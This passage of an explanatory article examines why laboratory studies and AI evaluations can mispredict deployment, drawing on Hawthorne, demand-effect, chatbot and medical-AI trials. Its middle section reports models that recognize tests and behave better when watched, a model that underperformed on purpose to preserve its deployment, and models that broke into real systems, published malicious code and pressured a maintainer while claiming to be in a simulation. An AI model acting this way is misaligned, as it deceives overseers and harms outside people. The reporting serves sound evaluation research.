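Levitt and List did find some weaker signs of an effect. After adjusting for long-term trends and the amount of light, they found that output was 3 to 4 percent higher during the experiments. The difference disappeared when they added controls for each month, which rules out a sudden jump when the experiments started or stopped but not a gradual rise. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1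 percent.

The workers knew about each change, so even if these small effects are real, they could be due to being observed, wanting to please or believing that better lighting helps. Researchers therefore cannot use the Hawthorne data to correct an AI trial for the effect of being observed.

### Dealers who did not know

A better test compares people who know about a study with people who do not. List (2006), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, did this with dealers at sports-card shows. Ordinary buyers struggle to judge a card's condition, so a dealer can give them a worse card than they asked for. List's buyers all asked for the same 1990 baseball card, offering either $20 for one that a professional grader would rate 9 out of 10 or $65 for a 10.

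Thirty dealers agreed to take part in an experiment and sold their cards in a room beside the show. Another part of the study covered 50 dealers who were at their own tables and did not know they were being studied. List then had every card professionally graded.

| | Average grade for $20 | Average grade for $65 | Average value for $20 | Average value for $65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers who knew | 8.1 | 9.1 | $19.73 | $41.33 |
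| Dealers who did not know | 7.1 | 8.2 | about $8 | about $20 |

At either price, dealers who knew about the experiment supplied a card about one grade better than dealers on the show floor did. They were also more honest. They made a specific claim about a card's quality in 10 sales, and the card was at least as good as promised every time. Dealers on the show floor made such claims in 53 sales, and the card was at least as good as promised in only 15.

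Scrutiny thus had a large effect on the level of quality, but whether it changed the effect of price depends on how we measure quality. The higher offer bought about one extra grade in both settings. But top grades are worth disproportionately more, so the higher offer bought about $22 of extra value in the experiment room and only about $12 on the floor. In an AI trial, scrutiny could likewise leave the difference in scores between groups unchanged but distort the difference in money or health.

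The comparison does not isolate scrutiny perfectly, because only the dealers in the experiment room had volunteered. However, List also ran more abstract versions of the experiment and found that adding realistic context in the laboratory changed behavior much less than moving to the show floor did. This makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains the difference.

### Measuring the wish to please

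Researchers usually try to reduce demand effects by hiding what they hope to find, but they cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead stated a hope openly and measured how much people responded. In an investment game, for example, they told one group that they expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would, and told another group that they expected people to invest less. If this open signal is at least as strong as any hint in an ordinary study, average behavior without demand effects should lie between the averages of the two groups.

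"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" tested whether people change their behavior when they are told what the researchers expect. It used 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 people online. One group was told that the researchers expected participants to do more of something, such as work or give money, and the other that they expected less. The two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. It ranged from almost zero for unpaid work to 0.29 for people deciding how much money to return to someone who had trusted them. Stronger wording, which told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favor, produced an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations. People will therefore change their behavior somewhat to please a researcher, but mainly when the request is clear.

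The method also puts bounds on a treatment effect. In one of the tasks, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and some of them earned a cent for every 100 points. The lowest plausible effect of pay is

(output of paid people asked for less) − (output of unpaid people asked for more),

and the highest reverses the two requests. The milder wording gave bounds of 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, while the stronger wording gave 0.23 and 1.21. Since even the wider range excludes zero, a wish to please cannot by itself explain why paid people worked harder.

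We can use these figures to estimate how much demand effects could bias an AI trial. Suppose people with an AI system try to make it look good, people without one try to do badly, and both groups respond as participants did to the milder wording. If requests for more and for less have equally strong effects, the trial will overstate the system's benefit by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is less than the standard error in a trial with 55 people per group, which is about 0.19. If both groups respond as participants did to the stronger wording, the trial will overstate the benefit by about 0.6 standard deviations. The smallest effect that a trial of this size can reliably detect is half a standard deviation.

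The milder wording is probably the better guide for most trials. But the participants in these experiments were anonymous and online, and someone sitting in a developer's office might be more eager to please. Participants also can't always tell what would please a developer. In a trial on biological weapons, some may think the company wants to find no danger, while others may assume it wants an impressive result.

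A developer could find out by adding the same signals to its own trial, asking some people in each group to do better than they normally would and others to do worse, and then calculating the bounds. This would require many more participants than Anthropic had in its trial of Claude Opus 4. It also wouldn't measure the effect of being observed, because de Quidt and colleagues varied what participants thought the researchers wanted, and everyone still knew they were in a study.

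### People who know they have an AI system

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a dummy pill so that nobody knows who has the real one. Researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that this is often impossible with AI, because participants openly converse with the system. The measured benefit may therefore partly reflect what participants expect of AI. Researchers can hide from graders which participants had the system, but this prevents only the graders' expectations from affecting the result. A trial that compares two models can make participants' expectations more equal by hiding which model each person has, as rater studies often do.

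Researchers who want to measure what the model itself contributes should try to remove the effect of expectancy, but a hospital that wants to predict what will happen when its nurses get the system should leave it in, provided that the nurses' expectations are like those of the participants. Expectations can change after a widely reported failure, or as people learn what a system can do, so a forecast may become outdated even if the model stays the same. Expecting AI to help does not guarantee that it will. The developers in METR's first trial expected it to save them time, but it slowed them down.

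*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose participants knew far more than usual about its purpose, because they were five of the paper's authors. They tried to reproduce published results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each made ten attempts, five by hand and five with a coding agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4. No one worked on a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the trial, but they all knew when they had the agent. Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long as attempts with the agent.

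The authors' hopes probably don't account for most of this difference. The agent finished 19 of its 25 attempts without help, so the authors had little opportunity to speed those up by trying harder. They could have unintentionally worked more slowly by hand, but they would have had to work at about half their normal speed to account for the whole difference. The three-hour limit also made the difference look smaller, because five of the attempts by hand reached it and none of those with the agent did.

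Other results from the trial are more open to bias. The authors judged for themselves where the agent had been useful, and reported that it helped set up the software in all 25 sessions. They also had no independently verified answers, so the trial measured their speed but not their accuracy. If they checked the agent's work less carefully than their own, the time saved on checking would be counted as a benefit of the agent.

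In most trials, the greater worry is that participants check an AI system's work more carefully than they would in private. Suppose 20 percent of the AI system's drafts contain a mistake, and the nurse finds three-quarters of the mistakes in the drafts she checks. When she writes letters herself, 12 percent contain a mistake, whether or not anyone is watching. If she checks every draft during the trial, only 5 percent of her letters will go out with a mistake, and the system will appear to make her more accurate. If she checks only a third of the drafts when nobody is watching, 15 percent of her letters will go out with a mistake, and the system will make her less accurate. The trial will also understate how much time the system saves her, because she spends more time checking during the trial.

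Participants may also avoid making requests that they would make in private. An employee might ask a chatbot at home how to cope with a drinking problem or how to hide that AI wrote her report, but ask neither question while a researcher is recording the conversation. If the model handles such requests badly, the study would then overestimate how well it behaves. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would have the same reason to keep quiet.

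People may try harder simply because a tool is new. This novelty effect is easy to confuse with the effect of being watched, but it can also occur in deployment, where users may experiment eagerly for a few weeks and then lose interest. Hiding the study from participants would not remove the novelty effect. A researcher would have to run the trial long enough to see whether the effort fades.

### Observers outside the laboratory

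Defenders of laboratory studies can reply that people are often watched outside the laboratory too. Employers may log their staff's chats, colleagues may review code, and AI developers may store conversations. Scrutiny in the laboratory therefore distorts a forecast only to the extent that it differs from scrutiny in deployment. If the nurse's hospital audits enough letters that she checks two-thirds of the drafts, 10 percent of her letters will contain a mistake. That is still lower than the 12 percent when she writes them by hand, but the improvement is much smaller than the trial suggested. Scrutiny can also be stronger in deployment than in the trial, for instance if her supervisor reads every letter.

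The sports-card experiment supports this reply. On the show floor, dealers who regularly did business in the area gave buyers a card about 1.5 grades better for $65 than for $20, while dealers from elsewhere gave almost nothing extra for the higher price. In the experiment room, List found no difference between the two kinds of dealer. The laboratory therefore predicted behavior better for the local dealers, who already had a reason to care about their reputation with buyers.

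List also sent people to buy old sports tickets, which no company graded professionally until June 2003. Before the plan to grade tickets became public, neither local dealers nor outsiders gave better tickets to buyers who paid more. After the announcement, only local dealers did. Dealers seem to have responded to scrutiny only when the buyer could verify a ticket's quality and might come back.

Chat logs that an employer stores but never reads may have little effect on how carefully staff check an AI system's answers. The logs may still discourage private requests, because employees don't know who will read them later. Scrutiny in deployment can therefore be strong for one kind of behavior and weak for another, and a trial may match it for only one of them.

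Researchers could measure the effect of scrutiny by varying it within a trial. They could tell a random half of the participants that a manager will read their conversations, and assure the rest that nobody at work will see them. If the system's benefit is much larger in the first group, a company that does not plan to review its staff's work should base its forecast on the second group. But even the second group would know researchers were studying them, so the trial could not reproduce the situation of someone alone at home who believes nobody will ever read the conversation.

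## Scrutiny of the model

An AI model, like a human participant, may behave differently in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. Most of the evidence comes from automated tests, but the same problem can affect rater studies and user trials if their prompts don't look like those of ordinary users.

Suppose a developer tests whether a customer-service model will lie to avoid paying a refund, and the customer is called John Doe and has order number 12345. The model may recognize that this is probably a test, mention this in its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer), and pay the refund because it thinks it is being tested. But a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then do what it would have done anyway. The result misleads the developer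 only if recognizing the test changes what the model does.

The argument that evaluation awareness makes forecasts unreliable has four steps. Test conversations contain cues that ordinary conversations lack, and models can detect those cues. Detecting them sometimes changes how a model behaves. The rate of misconduct in a test may therefore differ from the rate in deployment. The evidence is much stronger for the first two steps than for the third.

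### Recognizing a test and mentioning it

Joe Needham and colleagues studied how well models distinguish tests from deployment in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared real ChatGPT conversations with several kinds of test, all using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Automated monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) and for "metagaming," or reasoning about how its work is overseen.

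| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Public coding test (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Public mathematics test (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of the runs. The copy of the model that did the judging relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Its near-perfect score may mean only that these tests look very different from ordinary use.

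Asking a model whether it is in a test also raises a possibility that it might not have considered during the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but identified this as the purpose in 45 percent when asked afterwards.

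Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes it is being tested but does not put this into words. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that 43 percent of transcripts from its automated audits had a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a choice the model made. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

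### Does recognition change behavior?

In AISI's simulated exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But these three newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognizing the test. The link between suspicion and better behavior is only a correlation across a few models, which also differ in many other ways.

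An invented example shows how awareness alone could produce such a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 2 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of runs, its measured rate is

0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.4%.

If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in 80 percent of runs, its measured misbehavior rate falls to 3.6 percent. If both models suspect a test in only 5 percent of real conversations, each will misbehave in 9.6 percent of them. Comparing the two models' measured rates does not cancel this error, because the successor suspects a test in more of its evaluation runs.

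To test whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, researchers have to keep the model the same and vary the cue. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. It covers a single task, and it shows the effect of telling a model about a test, not what happens when the model recognizes one unaided.

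Anthropic has tried the opposite, suppressing a model's internal representation of being in a test. Claude Mythos Preview then behaved slightly worse, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a larger rise in deception than earlier models had. This is also causal evidence, but the intervention may change more than the model's awareness of the test. Recognizing a test therefore seems to change how some models behave, but there is no single correction that developers could apply to test results.

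### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

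Anthropic at first accepted that statement as an explanation but later changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output that the model had received during the incident, and the copies judged 79 percent of these pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing its task. A model's written statements about its surroundings are therefore an unreliable guide to what it can recognize.

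Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and found that the models responded differently:

- An internal research model had stopped its attack after it recognized a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it always stopped, and when they inserted one that the situation was simulated, it never did.
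- Claude Opus 4.7 already recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the target from 69 to 23 percent.
- Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11 to 88 percent. It acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays either way.

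AISI had a separate incident in July 2026 while testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

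Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed this attack in a simulation. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

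Anthropic had more success than AISI by adding a single line stating that the target was a live system on the public internet. With that line, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. The position of the information may explain part of the difference, since AISI had put its information in a summary of past work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the rules stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The comparison is also inexact because the two incidents involved different attacks.

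These results make it harder to tell whether a test overstates or understates misconduct. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in deployment, but one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it treats the harm as imaginary. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs, and in all of those runs it had correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. In AISI's exercises, the same model attempted to deliver malicious code in only 1 percent of runs. The two tests count different actions, and Anthropic's automated tester tries to provoke misconduct, so neither figure is a forecast of what Opus 5 would do on a real network.

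Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model has said that nothing is real.

### How models differ from human participants

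A model that behaves well because it recognizes an alignment test resembles a participant who tries to please the researcher. But developers don't have to tell a model that it is in a study. If they can make a test realistic enough, they can observe the model much as researchers observe people in a natural field experiment.

Researchers can also restart a model from the same point many times and change one sentence, as Anthropic did to see how Mythos 5 acted with and without a piece of evidence. This should make the effect of awareness easier to measure in models than in people.

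A researcher who worries that participants know too much about a study can recruit new ones, but new copies of a model would be just as likely to recognize a test, because they have all had the same training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates models for deception. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots," meaning situations set up to tempt it. It also acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

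### Evaluations built from past conversations

To make their test realistic, Williams and colleagues built it from users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of how often it would occur in deployment. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

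GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the conversations rebuilt in this way as tests, about the same share as for real conversations (5.4 percent).

The forecasts correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

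That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model worked about as well as the new method. The new method was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it did not do better on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful in the 11 cases where rates changed by at least half, and was closer in eight of them. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results but after the model's release, and they made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

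The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test software and the live product, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A forecast can therefore be poor even when the model can't tell that it is being tested.

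Tools are especially difficult to reproduce. A coding model may edit files or contact other systems, and letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original conversation, the relevant code and records of past responses, among other aids. With these, the simulation became so realistic that a model comparing it with a real session picked the wrong one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

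Researchers outside OpenAI cannot access its private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on the older conversations in WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time, so public conversations of this age are a weak substitute for recent data.

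The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it does not show how users would respond to the new model or how a long conversation would develop. The main forecasts left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Very rare failures may not appear in the sample. Past conversations cannot show what people will ask for once a model can do something new. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and a sample of ordinary chats would probably not have included one either.

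## Assigned tasks and real needs

Tests built from past conversations start with something a user wanted. In most studies with human participants, the researcher writes the problem, supplies the facts needed to solve it, and sets aside time for it. In deployment, people bring their own problems and have to describe them. This difference is part of the environment term in List's equation, and it can bias a forecast in either direction.

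Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot helps tenants get their deposits back. Participants in a trial read a page that gives the date the lease ended, the size of the deposit and the landlord's reasons for keeping it. The page makes the task easier in one way, because a real tenant may not know that the date matters and may just ask whether a landlord can keep the deposit. But if the chatbot asks whether the tenant photographed the apartment before leaving, a real tenant knows the answer, while a participant can only look for it on the page.

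### Calls about buses

Some early direct comparisons come from Let's Go, an automated telephone system that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh when the transit authority's staff were off duty. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared 200 calls from the public with 102 calls from 39 students, who phoned from a laboratory to complete three assigned tasks. A call counted as complete if the system gathered enough information to look up a bus and gave an answer, right or wrong. The system completed 80.7 percent of the students' calls and 67 percent of the public's. The students' rate was higher even though one of their tasks required a change of buses, which the system did not explicitly support.

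The students said more in each turn and had longer conversations. The public interrupted more, asked for help more often and used the telephone keypad more. One in five of the public's opening turns contained only background noise, compared with one in 50 of the students'. Many public callers already knew which bus they needed and began with its route number, while the students often began with a starting point or destination from their instructions. The comparison does not show how much of the difference in completion was due to the assigned tasks, because the two groups were made up of different people and the students called from a quieter place.

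Lower success in deployment would matter less to a developer if laboratory tests still identified the best system. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) compared several systems for the same bus service, both in a controlled test and with real callers. The callers in the controlled test were mainly speech researchers from around the world, who asked about journeys presented mostly as pictures. The organizers dropped the weakest of the four systems and connected the other three to real callers in July and August 2010.

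| System | Calls completed, controlled | Calls completed, live | Word error rate, controlled | Word error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

All three systems did worse with the public, but System 3's completion rate fell by 25 points and the others' by less than 5. System 3 was well ahead in the controlled test, but in live use it was behind System 4 and not clearly better than System 1. The difference between Systems 3 and 4 was about two and a half times its standard error in each test, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting the same number of points from every system's laboratory score would not have predicted the reversal.

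System 4 guided callers by asking for one piece of information at a time. System 3 gave less guidance and was the least likely of the three to confirm what it had heard. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers depended less than the public on how a system prompted them. If so, the controlled test hid the advantage of System 4's design, because the researchers making the calls did not need the guidance.

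The live figures are imperfect too, because Black and colleagues counted every call that ended without bus information as a failure. Some of those callers may have hung up because their bus had arrived, which doesn't happen in a laboratory.

### Ten written illnesses

Typing to a modern chatbot avoids speech recognition errors, but users can still leave out important facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to act out medical cases from a set of ten written by three doctors. One case was about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to list possible causes and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever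 they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full written cases, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, less often than the control group, and were no better at choosing what to do.

The drop from 94.9 to 34.5 percent is the difference between an automated test and a controlled user trial. Neither figure comes from deployment, so the drop does not measure a gap between lab and field. It does show how much results can change when a participant has to describe the case to the model and then use its reply.

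In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations. About 26 points of the drop therefore came from conversations in which the models never mentioned one, and at least 34 points came from participants who were given a relevant condition but left it out of their final answers.

Participants often caused the first loss by giving incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes and were inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

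The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A more complete description would not solve this problem unless it also led the model to make clear which condition was most likely.

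Naming a condition is also a proxy outcome, because a patient with a dangerous headache needs to get to a hospital whether or not they know what is wrong. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time. This drop is much smaller than the drop in naming conditions, partly because the models were not very good at choosing a course of action to begin with.

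### Acted symptoms and old models

It is uncertain how well the trial itself predicts real patients' behavior, because the participants did not have the illnesses they described. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written cases leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Someone in pain may try harder to get a useful answer, or may be too ill to read a long one. Participants also had a page of facts selected by a doctor, whereas a real patient has to decide what to mention. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the page does not cover.

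Some of these distortions also affect the control group, but acting as a patient may disadvantage chatbot users more. A participant can type phrases from the doctors' page into a search engine, but a chatbot is most useful when the user can answer its questions, which may be harder for someone playing a role. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that users may not benefit from a model's knowledge than that real patients would do better without a chatbot.

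The models are also old, since the trial ran from August to October 2024. No one appears to have repeated it with newer models, but two more recent studies each test part of the problem.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ask for missing information before they give advice. They ran the test in July 2026, using four cases that began with short, vague messages. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. Together, these could mean a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply.

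In nine of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced this to zero. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. All three responded to a complaint of chest pain with emergency warnings and questions.

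Hua and colleagues wrote the cases to bring out this problem and ran each one only once per model and condition, so the study does not show how often it occurs. It also involved no real patients. A patient who read a long reply to the end might still have found the right question, and the models corrected eight of nine dangerous plans once the patient mentioned them. But the study suggests that newer models will not necessarily ask the questions needed to make up for a poor description.

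*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with real symptoms. In this Google study, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own health problems to one of five randomly assigned chatbots. One used Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions about how to conduct the conversation. The other four either asked standard medical questions or kept the conversation going for several turns before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a health professional. On average, these four chatbots were 27.6 percent more accurate than the one without special instructions.

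Random assignment makes this good evidence that leading the interview helps when people describe real symptoms. The accuracy figures are a less certain forecast for all users, because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. Some reported one at the start of the study, so they may already have learned from a doctor which symptoms mattered. The participants were also Fitbit users, but this may not have mattered much, since the chatbot's accuracy was 77.7 percent in the main study and 72.6 percent among 1,509 people from a general US survey panel.

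Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in Bean's trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from the participants. But more than half of the drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The Fitbit study scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses but not the user's conclusion, so it does not show whether a better interview would prevent that part of the drop. A list of five diagnoses could even make it harder for users to choose the right one.

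### A chatbot with actors and with patients

Medical schools often train and test students with actors who play patients. Google used the same method to evaluate AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. In those studies, AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were at least as good as those of primary care doctors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tested it with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinic sent the conversation to the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

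AMIE still did well with real patients. Its list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went to their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Physicians rated its conversations more highly than those in the earlier studies with actors, though that may be because AMIE used a newer model.

AMIE's advantage over doctors in the earlier studies did not appear in the clinic. Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the overall quality of the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the treatment plans were. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. However, doctors in the earlier studies could communicate with the actors only by text, whereas those in the clinic could examine real patients, consult their records and read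 what the patients had told AMIE. The text-only restriction may therefore partly explain AMIE's earlier advantage.

Patients also trusted AMIE less than actors had. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. An actor with an invented medical history has no private information to protect, so the laboratory ratings of trust were likely to be too high. Patients also tended to rate AMIE's handling of their concerns lower than actors had.

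Unlike actors following a script, real patients sometimes bring a different problem from the one in their file. The study excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with their mental health, but two patients who met these exclusion criteria still reached the conversation. In both cases, the clinic had recorded a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to talk about.

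The study has several features that make AMIE's performance a poor guide to unsupervised use:

- A physician watched every conversation by screen sharing and spoke to the patient afterwards. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but in two cases they stepped in to rule out a possible emergency or to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. Patients also knew that someone was watching.
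- The clinic had already screened out people who needed emergency care. The study therefore did not test whether AMIE would send such a person to a hospital, which is one of the most important things a medical chatbot has to get right.
- Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to speak English as their primary language. They were younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

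A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out rare failures. If 3 percent of conversations needed to be stopped, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none. That rate would mean 30,000 such conversations for every million patients.

Because every participant used AMIE, the study cannot show whether patients were better off than they would have been without it. The diagnosis used to score AMIE was also not fully independent of it, because the clinicians could see AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a doctor adopted a wrong suggestion from AMIE in one of these cases, the study would have counted it as correct. Such errors probably don't explain most of AMIE's success, since its accuracy was also high in the cases with a confirming test.

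AMIE's 90 percent is compatible with the 34.5 percent in Bean's trial because Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, while Bean and colleagues scored what participants wrote down after using a chatbot. AMIE's patients also did not have to act on the list alone, since they were about to see a professional who could use it. A developer who wanted to offer AMIE directly to the public would need to find out what people do when no appointment follows.

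### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid recruiting people by having another model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their ten cases, giving a model the case and the questions and having it consult the medical chatbot as a participant would. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than the real participants did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

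Besides overstating success, the simulation was not much use for predicting which cases would cause the most trouble. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another at choosing what to do, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases per model, but they give little reason to rely on the simulation.

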